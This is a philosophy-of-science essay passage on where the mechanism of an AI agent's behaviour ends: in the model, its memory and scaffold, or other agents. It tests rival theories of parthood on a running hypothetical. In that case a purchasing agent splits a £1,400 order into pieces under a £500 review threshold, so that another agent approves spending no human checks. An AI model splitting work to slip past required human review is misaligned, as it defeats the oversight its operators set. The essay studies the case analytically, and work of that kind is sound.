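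Rupert also thought that psychologists should study whatever persists while its surroundings change, as a child persists while moving from one toy to the next. For AI agents, what persists depends on the comparison. Across companies, the model persists, because many companies run the same one unchanged. Within one company, the memory and scaffold may last longer than the model, because the company can switch to a newer model and keep its files. As for the approving agent, Rupert deliberately set aside groups such as a ship's navigation team, so we can't infer from his argument whether two agents can share a mechanism.

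### Interpretability as the study of the network alone

The narrow view resembles the way in which many interpretability researchers define their subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network in isolation.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to useful fictions.
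- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show it to be wrong.

Some writers draw the line between a model and a *system* very close to the network. For them, adding even a simple rule for picking a word from the model's probabilities turns the model into a system.

The case for looking inside networks is that training leaves structure there, and this structure is itself an implicit explanation of what the network does. A proposed explanation therefore has to match the network's activations at each layer, since one that only predicts the right outputs may describe a different process. Networks are also unusually easy to study because researchers can measure any activation exactly and change it at will.

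Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is best read as a division of labor. They don't claim that mechanisms stop at the edge of the network, and none of this shows that they do. They call the focus on models a historical accident, since the field happened to settle on methods that suit models. They think a mechanistic study of whole systems is feasible and see room for a new field to pursue it. They write that "though models may think, only systems behave." They expect explanations of the model to fall short when a system combines many model outputs, when something in the model only points to a process elsewhere, and when several agents interact, as in a flock of birds or a market.

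### The best case for stopping at the model

A stronger argument for the narrow view starts from the *forward pass*, one run of a context through the network to produce probabilities for the next piece of text. In the purchasing example, the scaffold copied text, checked formats and ran tools, but the idea of splitting the order came from the purchasing agent's forward passes. The note could affect those passes only by being in the context. The network would have computed the same probabilities if an employee had typed the same words in the same place, so the note's history made no further difference. The mechanism therefore seems to run from the context to the output, and whatever put the note in the context seems to be an outside cause.

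The argument also draws on the fact that copies of a model share their dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Suppose the model tends to split orders whenever its context contains a spending limit and a complaint about delays. Every copy then has this tendency, so discovering it helps explain split orders at every company that uses the model. Discovering one company's note explains only what happened there. Developers can also look for the tendency before release, when they don't yet know what scaffolds and notes their customers will use.

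On this view, the note triggered a disposition in the purchasing agent's model, the approving agent's model had a harmless disposition to approve any order within the limit, and everything else was part of the circumstances.

### Testing the argument on the purchasing example

Suppose the model splits 60% of large orders when its context includes a note about delays, and 2% otherwise. A company that has the note in every context can expect about 60 split orders from 100 large requests, while a company that uses the same model without the note can expect about two. Both percentages describe the model's dispositions, but those dispositions don't determine how often the note will be present.

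More formally, let *f* be the function from contexts to probabilities that the network computes. At step *t*, software draws an output a<sub>t</sub> from f(c<sub>t</sub>), and the scaffold, *h*, builds the next context:

c<sub>t+1</sub> = h(c<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t</sub>)

Here e<sub>t</sub> is what tools, memory and other agents return. If we understood *f* completely, we would know what the model is likely to do in any context. To predict which contexts will arise, we also need *h* and e<sub>t</sub>.

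An account of a mechanism can fairly leave out how often its triggers occur, just as a full account of why glass breaks doesn't predict how many stones people will throw. But unlike glass, a model influences what it later encounters, because its outputs help determine its later contexts. If the note that triggers the behavior began as the model's own output, the model and scaffold produced the trigger together.

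The sequence of events is harder for this view to explain. The request went through the purchasing agent's passes, and the approvals came from the approving agent's. No single pass contained the whole route from request to approvals, so even a perfect reading of the activations in any one pass would miss it.

The same difficulty arises within a single output. A model writes one piece of text per pass, and after each pass, software picks the next piece and adds it to the context. By the time the model produces the second order, the first order is part of its input. If everything that arrives as input is outside the mechanism, the first order is outside the mechanism that produced the second. (Software often saves activations from earlier passes to avoid repeating work, but the network could recompute them from the text.)

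Almost everyone would want to count a model's own half-finished sentence as part of the mechanism. The natural way to do that is to include the loop that feeds each piece of text back to the model, but that loop is ordinary software outside the network. A note that the model wrote last week took a similar route, from output to storage to context, with a longer delay. Anyone who includes the sentence but excludes the note needs a reason to treat them differently, and the length of the delay doesn't seem like a very good one.

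The narrow view is still quite convincing about the splitting of the order. Once the context was in place, the model needed only the basic loop to produce the three orders, and it would have the same tendency at other companies. For the unreviewed spending, the view's defenders have to concede that no one model's mechanism covers what happened. They can say that several mechanisms ran in sequence, each inside a model and linked to the next by ordinary causes. They can also reasonably borrow the embedded view's description of the note and the scaffold as things the models depended on.

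That position is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that the company could stop the unreviewed spending without changing any mechanism that the narrow view recognizes. Making its scaffold add up all the orders from one request would be enough. Defenders of the view can accept this, since moving the radiator away from a balloon also stops the balloon from swelling without changing how balloons swell.

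## Whether experiments can tell a part of a mechanism from an outside cause

A balloon swelling in the heat of a radiator will stop if someone moves the radiator, which is an outside cause, or makes a hole in the rubber, which is a part. An experiment that only takes something away therefore can't distinguish an outside cause from a part. Philosophers of science have looked for combinations of experiments that can.

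### Changing the part and changing the whole

Carl Craver proposed the best-known combination of experiments in a 2007 book on neuroscience. On his account, something is a part of a mechanism if changing it changes the behavior of the whole and changing the behavior of the whole changes it. He called this *mutual manipulability*.

*How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) illustrates the idea with research on monkeys' sense of touch. In the 1960s a team applied a vibrating stimulus to the skin of awake monkeys and found neurons that fired in time with the vibration. On that evidence alone, the firing could have been a by-product of touch, like the extra blood flow that brain scanners detect. In 1998 another team trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one of them with electrical pulses sent straight to those neurons. The monkeys did the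 task as well as before. So touching the animal changes the neurons' activity, and changing that activity changes what the animal reports.

In symbols, let φ be what the candidate part does and ψ the behavior of the whole. The test requires that

- setting φ to a new value changes ψ (a *bottom-up* experiment), and
- setting ψ to a new value changes φ (a *top-down* experiment).

Craver also required the candidate to be located inside the whole. Both changes have to be *ideal interventions*, a term from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing can affect another only through the first. To test whether fever makes people drowsy, for example, you can't use a drug that lowers fever but also causes drowsiness directly.

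Kaplan proposed using this test to settle the debate over extended minds. It doesn't require a definition of thinking, which Adams and Aizawa and their opponents haven't been able to agree on, and it doesn't depend on how tightly things are connected.

Gravity is an example of how the test is supposed to work. In one experiment, people reached for targets under about half and about twice normal gravity, and their movements changed. But reaching doesn't change gravity, so Kaplan counts gravity as a background condition. Kaplan says the same of the wall a gecko clings to. The gecko sticks through weak forces between molecules in the wall and in the millions of tiny hairs on its feet, so changing the wall's surface changes the grip, but gripping doesn't change the surface.

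Tuna can swim about seven times faster than estimates based on their muscles alone would allow, partly because they make small whirlpools with their tails and push off them. The whirlpools affect the swimming and the swimming affects the whirlpools, so Kaplan counts them as parts of the swimming mechanism. Ocean currents driven by the weather are not parts, however much they help, because the swimming doesn't affect them. Otto's notebook also counts as a part, because Otto would presumably revise it while using it. Kaplan admits, though, that a thought experiment is no substitute for a real one.

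By this standard, notes that an agent writes and rewrites as it works are like the tuna's whirlpools, and an instruction that never changes is like the gecko's wall.

Kaplan sensibly rules out gravity and the gecko's wall as parts, but the test doesn't support those verdicts. Kaplan says that passing both halves of the test is enough to make something a part, but that failing doesn't show that it isn't one. Craver's original version did exclude things, but only if they failed both halves, and Craver and colleagues point out that it left mixed cases undecided. Gravity and the wall are mixed cases, since changing them changes the behavior but changing the behavior doesn't change them.

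### Why critics say nobody can cleanly change a whole

The more serious objection concerns top-down experiments. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* uses the example of a mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Potassium leaves certain cells, the pressure in them drops, and their tissue collapses. Under Craver's test, showing that the potassium is part of the mechanism requires an ideal intervention on the folding that changes the potassium, and touching the plant looks like one.

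But the folding consists of what happens in the cells, so nothing can change the folding without changing some of those events as well. There are three ways in which a touch could affect both:

1. The touch causes the folding, which causes the potassium release.
2. The touch causes the potassium release, which causes the folding.
3. The touch causes both, by separate routes.

Options 1 and 2 treat a whole and its part as cause and effect. Most philosophers of mechanisms reject this, because an event can't cause something it includes. David Lewis's example was that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause you to speak its first half. Option 3 breaks the rule that an ideal intervention on the folding may affect the potassium only through the folding. The touch reaches the potassium without going through the folding, and philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed*. Every way of changing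 a whole has this defect, so if mutual manipulability is what makes something a part, no mechanism has any parts.

The same is true of the purchasing system. Nobody can change "unreviewed spending" directly. An experimenter has to send a request, edit an order or switch off an agent, and each of these affects spending by changing a step in the process.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Bert Leuridan accepts that parts and wholes cause each other. Woodward loosened the definition of an ideal intervention so that intervening on a whole may also change whatever it consists of. But Baumgartner and Gebharter showed that parts and wholes then count as causing each other, unless one adds a rule that causes come before their effects. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* divides the phenomenon into stages. When a mouse swims through a maze, an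 early stage of the swim can affect its brain's map of the maze, and the map can affect a later stage. The map doesn't cause the whole swim, because making the map is part of swimming the maze.

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already argued that many supposed relations between parts and wholes are really causal, and that a mechanism's parts lie causally between its input and its output. Craver and two colleagues built their new test on this idea.

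### Matched interlevel experiments

In 2021 Craver and colleagues replaced mutual manipulability with a test called *matched interlevel experiments*. They describe the phenomenon by its input, ψ<sub>in</sub>, and its output, ψ<sub>out</sub>. When a roundworm backs away from a touch on the head, the touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. The experimenter no longer has to change the whole and can instead trigger the input and observe what follows.

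The test has four conditions. In the table, 1 means that something happens and 0 that it doesn't.

| Condition | In symbols | For one of the worm's touch neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | With ψ<sub>in</sub> = 1 and φ set to 0, ψ<sub>out</sub> changes or fails to occur | Disable the neuron and touch the head. The worm doesn't back away as usual. |
| Stimulate | With φ set to 1, ψ<sub>out</sub> = 1 | Pass current into the neuron. The worm backs away. |
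| Observe | With ψ<sub>in</sub> set to 1 and ψ<sub>out</sub> = 1, φ = 1 | Touch the head and record from the neuron. It fires as the worm backs away. |
| Match | φ is of the same kind under all three conditions, and its values overlap | The firing that the experimenter blocks or produces is like the firing that a touch produces. |

The last condition prevents some bad inferences. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in irregular bursts, and an experimenter gets the worm to back away by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. These are different activities, and calling both "activation" hides that. Amounts matter too, because extreme overstimulation can kill the neuron, while brushing the worm's head makes it fire faster but will never kill it. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of how close a match has to be.

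Passing the test is evidence that something is a part, but on their view *causal betweenness* is what makes it one. This means that the input helps to produce what the candidate does, and what the candidate does helps to produce the output. The candidate does not have to be inside any particular object, so they drop Craver's old requirement about location. That makes the test attractive for agent systems, which have no physical boundary like skin.

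Craver and colleagues also say that the test misses some parts. The bottom bracket of a bicycle is the fitting in the frame that holds the axle between the pedals. If you remove it, pedaling no longer moves the bicycle, but you can't make the bicycle move by acting on the bracket, and pedaling doesn't change it. It is a standing condition, and they still count it as a part. The test can also miss a kidney. Each of a pair can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one may have no measurable effect, even though both were regulating it.

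### Running the test on the purchasing agents

In the purchasing example, ψ<sub>in</sub> is the request for £1,400 of equipment, and ψ<sub>out</sub> is £1,400 spent without anyone checking the purchase. The candidate part is the stored note that larger orders get held up, and φ is the note's text entering the purchasing agent's context.

An experimenter can *inhibit* the note by deleting it and then sending the request. At the rates supposed earlier, unreviewed spending should become rare. A single run would prove little, because the model's outputs are partly random. But repeating the run hundreds of times from an identical starting point is easy with software, and no one can do that with a worm. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they compared the same models with and without memory.

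To *stimulate*, the experimenter puts the note into a fresh agent that has never had one. If the agent then receives the same request, the rate of splitting should rise from 2% to 60%. But the condition requires the part to set off the output without the usual input. The experimenter who passes current into the worm's neuron doesn't also touch its head. The equivalent is to insert the note and send no request, and then the agent buys nothing, so strictly speaking the note fails. One could reasonably reply that the note, like many parts, works together with an input, and that the condition suits parts that can set off the output by themselves.

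To *observe*, send the request, confirm that the money went out, and look in the log to see whether the scaffold copied the note into the context. It did. But Craver and colleagues want this experiment to show that the input *drives* the candidate's activity, so one also has to send a £60 request for toner and look again. The answer depends on how the scaffold works:

- Some scaffolds search the memory for notes that bear on the request. The note then turns up for the £1,400 request and stays in its file for the toner. The size of the request makes a difference to whether the model receives the note, and the note passes.
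- Other scaffolds load the entire memory file every time. The note then turns up for the toner too, and it behaves like the bicycle's bracket.

To *match*, the experimenter has to insert the note that the agent would ordinarily receive, in its usual place. Inserting "split large orders so that the reviewer never sees them" would probably produce split orders, but that is a different message, much as 80 pulses per second is a different kind of firing. Ten copies of the real note at the end of the context might also have an effect that one copy at the beginning wouldn't.

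#### A note from the same task, and a fixed rule

Suppose instead that the memory is empty at first. The model requests a single order for £1,400, and the ordering tool returns a message saying that a person will review it within six days. The model's next output includes a note: "Equipment for design team, £1,400. Single order held for review. Place as three orders." The scaffold saves the note, clears the crowded context, and starts a new one with the note in it. The model then requests three orders.

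This note does much better on the test. It would not exist without the request, so it passes *observe* even with the toner as a comparison. Deleting it between the two contexts should prevent the split. The note may even pass the strict version of *stimulate*, because it contains the task. A fresh agent that finds it in memory might well place the three orders without any employee's request. If so, the note lies between input and output as clearly as the worm's neuron does.

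The company has put the rule that orders over £500 need human review in the *system prompt*, the fixed instructions that the scaffold places at the start of every context. If an engineer deletes the rule from the purchasing agent's prompt, the model has no reason to split the order. It sends one order for £1,400, and the approving agent, which still has its own copy of the rule, holds it for human review. So the rule passes *inhibit*. But restating the rule to an idle agent does not make it buy anything, and the rule is in the context in the same words whether the employee wants toner or equipment, so it is a standing condition, like the bracket.

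If a company copied the old note word for word into the system prompt, the note would behave exactly like the rule, so this difference doesn't come from the wording of the two notes and the rule.

#### One approver or two

The approving agent passes easily. If the scaffold holds any order that lacks an approval, switching off the approving agent stops the spending. When the agent is sent three typed orders for £480, £480 and £440, with no employee's request behind them, it approves all three and £1,400 is spent. The log shows the same three approvals when a real request comes in.

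An experiment is no evidence about the approving agent's part in the original spending if it forces an approval unlike the agent's real ones. For example, an engineer could override the agent so that it approves a single order for £1,400. The money would go out unreviewed, but in the ordinary run the agent never approves an order above its limit.

If the company adds a second approving agent and lets either one approve an order, the test has the same problem as with the two kidneys. Switching off one approver changes nothing, because the other takes over. An auditor who switches them off one at a time will conclude that neither makes a difference, even though both may have been approving split orders all year. Switching off both reveals their effect, but the auditor has to know that there is a second approver, and backups are common in software. The warning about delays might also be duplicated,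 say in a note and in a summary of last month's orders, and deleting either copy alone might have no effect.

### Objections to the new test

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think the replacement fails, partly because it no longer separates parts from everything else. Passing the test shows that something is a part, but failing it doesn't show that the thing is not a part, so the test can never place anything outside a mechanism. They call it biased toward extended minds because it could count a notebook as part of a mind but could never exclude one.

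This criticism is fair in a dispute about boundaries. The narrow view of agents holds that notes, scaffolds and other agents are *not* parts of the mechanism, and no result of this test could support that claim, no matter how many notes fail it. The test can still be useful for showing that something is a part.

Craver and colleagues say the bracket is causally between pedaling and moving because it belongs to an event that happens between them, the turning of the axle. Baumgartner and Casini object that pedaling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket is between the two only in space and time. Counting all standing conditions as parts would keep the bracket in the mechanism, but it would also make gravity, mild weather and the friction of the road parts of cycling. The natural solution is to count only standing conditions that belong to the bicycle, but the new test is supposed to work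 without naming any object that acts.

The same choice arises for the £500 rule. If the rule is part of the mechanism because the spending depends on it, then the electricity supply and the supplier's opening hours are parts too. We could instead count the rule as a part because it belongs to the purchasing system, but we would first have to decide what that system includes.

Baumgartner and Casini also show that something can pass all four conditions without carrying any influence from input to output. Their proof uses abstract equations, but a version for agents could look like this. In tests, an engineer puts the note into short contexts by hand, and it strongly affects the splitting. In the live system, the scaffold retrieves the same note when the request comes in, but the context is so long that the note has no effect, and the model splits the order because the employee wrote "I need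 this by Friday". The note passes *inhibit* and *stimulate* in the tests and *observe* in the live system, and its wording matches, even though it contributed nothing to the live run.

As a remedy, they suggest an existing kind of experiment that keeps the background fixed, blocks the other routes from input to output, and checks whether changing the input still changes the output. For agents, this mostly means running every experiment on the same version of the model and scaffold, with contexts of realistic length. That seems like a modest addition to the 2021 test rather than a reason to abandon it.

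They also note that *observe* and either *inhibit* or *stimulate* are enough if the aim is only to show a causal path from input to output. When the scaffold retrieves the older note by searching, the note passes *inhibit* and *observe*, so its failure on the strict version of *stimulate* no longer matters much.

Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) defended the new test in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, before these criticisms appeared. They respond mainly to the older argument about fat-handed interventions, replying that a top-down experiment under this test only sets off the input, so it never has to act on a whole and its parts at once. They also value the test because it comes from scientific practice and favors neither side in advance.

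Gillett and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of colored blocks on a screen. A person relying fully on memory would have needed to check the pattern only about four times. But people usually looked at it before picking up a block, apparently to get the color, and again before putting it down, to get the position. When they had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen, the task took about three times as long, even though they could still see the pattern. Gillett and colleagues conclude that the eye movements perform some of the functions that psychologists had attributed to memory in the brain.

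The case is persuasive, but it includes only the *observe* and *inhibit* experiments. Nobody moved the participants' eyes to test whether copying followed. So the defenders' best example doesn't meet the full 2021 standard, and one has to accept Baumgartner and Casini's point that two of the experiments can be enough.

The block-copying task also raises the worry that the test counts trivial parts. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, observes that people's arm movements pass the test, since copying blocks changes how the arm moves and holding the arm still prevents the copying. Nobody would conclude that people remember with their arms. Krickel proposes counting only what remains a part however one measures the ability. If people described the pattern aloud, they wouldn't need their arms, but they would plausibly still need to move their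 eyes.

An agent's ordering tool is like an arm in this respect. It is clearly part of the mechanism for spending £1,400. But to study why the model tends to split large orders, an experimenter could leave the tool out and ask the model for a written purchasing plan.

### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their *No De-Coupling* theory, first published in 2017. It turns the objection about fat-handed interventions into a definition of a part. If nobody can ever change a whole without also directly changing some of its parts, this unbreakable link can be used to identify the parts.

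Let V be a set of variables that includes the phenomenon ψ and a smaller set of candidates, Φ = {φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub>}. A candidate is a part of the mechanism for ψ if, and only if, it belongs to some set Φ that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** Whenever the activities in Φ occur, they take place within the region of space and time in which ψ occurs.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of ψ in V also causes a change in at least one member of Φ, by a separate route.
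- **Minimality.** No member of Φ is redundant. If one could remove a member and Coupling would still hold, the set is too large.
- **No De-Coupling.** Coupling continues to hold however many further causes of ψ one adds to V.

Researchers can only gather evidence for the last condition, by repeatedly trying to change the whole without changing any of the candidates. If enough serious attempts fail, they may infer that the candidates make up the mechanism.

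Unlike the 2021 test, this theory also gives a criterion for what is not a part. It counts both kidneys as parts because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not to the same one. It excludes the bracket because the bracket and the bicycle's movement have no common causes.

If the set for the purchasing agents contains only the model's splitting of the order, an engineer can break the coupling by making the scaffold add up all orders from one request. This changes the unreviewed spending without changing the splitting, so the splitting can't be the entire mechanism. If the set also includes how the scaffold and the approving agent handle the orders, the engineer's change affects the set as well, and the coupling survives this attempt to break it.

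Which steps belong to the mechanism depends a lot on how one describes the phenomenon. If "unreviewed spending" means only that the money left the account, the final payments alone are coupled to it, and Minimality would seem to remove every earlier step. To keep the splitting and the approvals in the mechanism, one has to describe the phenomenon as a process that includes them.

This problem is more acute for parthood. The test for parthood is whether one region of space and time contains another, so applying it requires knowing which region the whole occupies. For a mouse or a mimosa that region is obvious, and Baumgartner and Casini say that writers on mechanisms take it for granted. An agent system has no such obvious region. The model may run in one company's data center, the scaffold on another company's server and the memory in a database somewhere else, and the same chips may process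 an unrelated user's request a moment later.

If we name the purchasing system as the whole, all of these places belong to it, and the approving agent meets the condition. If we name the model as the whole, the approving agent and every stored note fail the condition before anyone runs an experiment. The theory would then confirm the narrow view only because we assumed it at the start.

Gillett and colleagues answered a similar charge against mutual manipulability, which also has a parthood condition. They said the condition doesn't assume the conclusion, because being inside something isn't enough to make a thing part of its mechanism. A passenger's hat is inside the car but does nothing to make it go. This answers a critic who fears that naming a large whole will make everything inside it count as part of the mechanism. It doesn't help against someone who names a small whole to exclude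 things, because parthood is a necessary condition and anything outside the whole fails it.

### Results for memory, scaffold and other agents

The scaffold has to be divided into parts before any of the tests can apply to it. Some of its operations vary with the request, such as running the ordering tool three times and passing three separate orders to the approving agent. Stopping these operations stops the spending, and triggering them by hand causes it. But the line of code that makes the scaffold send each order for a separate check is the same for every request, so it is another bracket.

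The table applies each test to the unreviewed spending. The No De-Coupling column assumes that the whole is the company's purchasing system, described step by step.

| Candidate | Mutual manipulability, as Kaplan uses it | Matched interlevel experiments | No De-Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's splitting of the order | Part | Part | Part |
| Older note, loaded for every request | Background | Undecided | Not a part |
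| Note written during the task | Part | Part | Part |
| £500 rule in the system prompt | Background | Undecided | Not a part |
| Scaffold's handling of the three orders | Part | Part | Part |
| Scaffold's code for separate checks | Background | Undecided | Not a part |
| Approvals by a single approving agent | Part | Part | Part |
| Approvals by one of two interchangeable agents | Undecided | Undecided until both are off | Part |

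If the whole were the model alone, the last column would read "not a part" in every row except the first. The 2021 test doesn't settle whether the £500 rule is a part, but Craver and colleagues would probably call it one on other grounds, as they do the bracket.

The tests agree more than the debate over them suggests. Under these tests, anything that responds to the request during the run and then affects the outcome is part of the mechanism, whether it is in the network, a file or another agent. For the unreviewed spending, this favors the wide view, unless one assumes from the start that the model is the whole system. The tests disagree about things that stay fixed during the run, and some philosophers doubt that any experiment could settle those cases.

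An auditor who searched only for parts that pass the experiments would miss the older note and the code for separate checks, which are the items in the table that the company could most easily correct.

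## The view that the boundary depends on what is being explained

A heart pumps blood, and it also makes the thump that a doctor hears through a stethoscope. The chest wall carries the thump to the doctor, but it doesn't help pump blood. So how far the heart's mechanism extends depends on which of the two we are explaining.

Most philosophers of mechanisms accept that a mechanism's boundary depends on what is being explained. The third view of agent systems applies this point to the dispute between the narrow and wide views. If the third view is right, an agent has no single mechanism, and so no single boundary.

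The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a mechanistic explanation can target either a capacity or behavior of some whole or the end state of a process. Splitting an order is a behavior of the purchasing agent. £1,400 having been spent without anyone checking is the end state of a process that no single component carried out. Someone who asks why "the agent" did it could be asking about either.

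### One system, three boundaries

Suppose we want to explain why the model wrote a split order. The phenomenon starts when the finished context reaches the purchasing agent's model and ends with three lines requesting orders. The note about delays is already in that context, so it is an input. The approving agent hasn't done anything yet.

If we want to explain why the company spent £1,400 without review, the phenomenon starts earlier, with the employee's request, and ends later, when the money has gone. The approving agent now falls between those two points, and so does the note if the scaffold retrieved it because of the request.

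The company might also want to know why this went on for a month. Suppose that after each quick delivery, the model's output included a line for the memory file, such as "three orders, all arrived in two days". Suppose also that the finance department gets a monthly report listing only orders over £500. The purchases then change the memory, which affects later purchases. The report is part of the explanation too, because it would normally alert someone to heavy spending but never includes the split orders.

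| | Writes a split order | Spends £1,400 unreviewed | Keeps doing so for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's model | Part | Part | Part, though a newer model could replace it halfway |
| Stored notes | Input | Part, if the request triggers their retrieval | Part |
| Approving agent | Outside | Part | Part |
| Monthly report | Outside | Outside | Part |

The month-long case also shows that what counts as fixed can depend on how long we watch, which experiments on a single run left unsettled. A note that the scaffold loads for every request stays the same throughout a run, so it looks like a standing condition. Over a month, the agent may rewrite the note several times in response to its own purchases.

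The third view explains why both of its rivals seemed partly right, which is a strong point in its favor. The narrow view accounted convincingly for the splitting of the order but awkwardly for the unreviewed spending, and the wide view did the reverse. If these are different phenomena, the narrow view can be right about the first and the wide view about the second.

### Why experiments might not be enough

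Baumgartner and Wilutzky (2017) argue in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that no experiment can establish that something outside the brain is part of a thinking process, and that people have to settle the question on pragmatic grounds.

In the block-copying experiment, the experimenter kept people's eyes still as they copied. Someone who counts eye movements as part of the copying will say this interfered with the process itself. Someone who thinks the process happens only in the brain will say it deprived the process of some information. Both expect slower copying, so the result can't decide between them.

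They also argue that, because every intervention on a whole is fat-handed, the results always fit a rival model in which the supposed part and the whole are separate effects of a common cause. Experiments can count against a candidate part by showing that it and the whole can vary independently, but can never conclusively show that it is a part.

The choice between the two models then depends on general virtues of theories. A model with parts explains why nobody manages to change the whole without changing its parts, and it makes the bolder prediction that nobody ever will. The rival model is simpler because it needs only causes and effects, and it may also fit better with what most cognitive scientists already assume. Baumgartner and Wilutzky suspect that each side will prefer the virtues that favor its own conclusion, which would leave the dispute unresolved.

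The argument about rival explanations is weaker for agent systems than for minds. It assumes that a phenomenon is something more than its parts. Baumgartner and Wilutzky find this very plausible for mental phenomena but possibly open to question in sciences such as chemistry. It isn't plausible for the £1,400 of spending, which is just the three payments, so the spending and the payments can't plausibly be separate effects of the employee's request.

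The problem about interpreting experiments also arises here. When an engineer deletes the note, they either remove a part or withhold an input, and we can say which once we know whether the phenomenon starts with the request or with the finished context. The original mutual manipulability test takes boundaries from the definition of the phenomenon, then picks out what matters inside them. Baumgartner and Wilutzky themselves point out that it was never meant to find boundaries.

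### When extension is trivial

A model produces only text, so any phenomenon that ends with a payment, a deleted file or a sent email must include some software outside the model. The wide view is therefore true of nearly everything that agents do. This is a weak point in its favor, since nobody denied that a model needs a tool to place an order.

Krickel calls the equivalent problem for human minds the *Challenge of Trivial Extendedness*. The arm movements in the block-copying task are an example. She proposes counting something as part of the mechanism only if it remains a part however the ability is tested.

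This makes it much easier to exclude a part than to include one, because a single version of the test without the part is enough to exclude it, while including it takes evidence from every version. This applies equally to brain regions and notebooks.

Hand gestures are one of the better candidates for a part of a cognitive mechanism that lies outside the brain. People gesture on the phone and in the dark, they gesture more as a task gets harder, and they do worse at some problems when they aren't allowed to gesture. Krickel thinks gestures may well be part of the mechanism for solving spatial problems, though perhaps not of the mechanism for communicating. The claim that gesturing is thinking is therefore false unless it specifies which ability is meant.

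We can adapt this remedy to the purchasing example by asking how a large purchase gets past review. Suppose the company replaces the ordering tool with paper forms and the approving agent with a clerk who receives one form at a time. The purchase still gets through, so neither the tool nor the second model is essential. What remains in both versions is that something divides the request and something else checks the pieces separately. The separate checking happens outside the purchasing agent's model, and it matters in a way that the ordering tool doesn't. (Krickel compares mechanisms only within one kind of object, and one could object that a company with a clerk is a different kind of system.)

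### Questions without a location

Some philosophers think that people who debate where extended minds are located are trying to locate something that has no location. In *What is left of the active externalism debate?*, Loughlin and Zahidi separate the question of what makes an activity mental from that of which mechanisms carry it out.

Loughlin and Zahidi compare being mental to being money. A coin's metal and size help explain how it works in a shop, but they don't make it money. An identical disc from the same machine wouldn't be money if the proper institution hadn't authorized it. Or suppose one person is writing a letter while another person's hand makes random marks on paper. Their brains no doubt differ, but Loughlin and Zahidi say that only the first activity is writing because of shared practices, such as the use of words and sentences. They conclude that being mental, unlike a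 mechanism, has no location, so there is nothing to extend.

A critic of this view could reply that practices only allow us to apply the word "writing". Its defenders answer that without any practices, we would have no basis for calling either activity writing. This is convincing for writing and money, but less so for seeing a tree, which animals did long before anybody had such practices.

Their distinction is useful for unsafe behavior even if they are wrong about minds. Whether the three payments were a breach depends on what the company requires, so it makes little sense to ask whether the breach was in the model or in the scaffold, but we can still ask where the process that led to the payments took place.

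### Whether safety is a property of models

AI safety researchers have had a similar dispute, mostly without philosophical arguments. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that, with a few exceptions, one can't ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it.

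Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. The only way to guarantee that a model never helps with phishing is to make it refuse to write any emails. They therefore wanted most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email scanners.

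They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument was weaker for some other failures. They also made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the wider system or the context of use, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

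These positions are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, not where a mechanism ends. Retraining the company's purchasing model never to split orders might work very well, even though the mechanism of the unreviewed spending also includes the approving agent.

Both sides have since paid more attention to agents and institutions. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a proposal to evaluate agents more holistically, and that they suggest measuring reliability separately from accuracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the two argue for spreading defenses across society, for example by helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic biology. They think that limiting access to advanced models might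 help in the short run, but that relying on such limits is brittle because openly available models are only months behind.

O'Keefe puts more emphasis on the behavior of agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings should have "a strong motivation to obey the law" and refuse illegal orders. They think this matters especially in government, where legal immunity often makes it hard to hold anyone responsible later. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) also look beyond the model, distinguishing between evaluating a model alone, a model within a larger system, and a person who has access to either. They also report discussion of how the law should divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and the AI itself.

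Each side is right about a different agent in the purchasing example. The approving agent, like the model that writes the phishing email, never receives the information that would reveal the problem, so better training wouldn't help it much. The purchasing agent's model had the request, the limit and the note in its context, so a stronger disposition to follow rules might have been enough.

Engineers can often supply missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving only verified users access to outputs that could be useful or dangerous, so that the decision depends on who is asking. Similarly, the company could send the original request to the approving agent.

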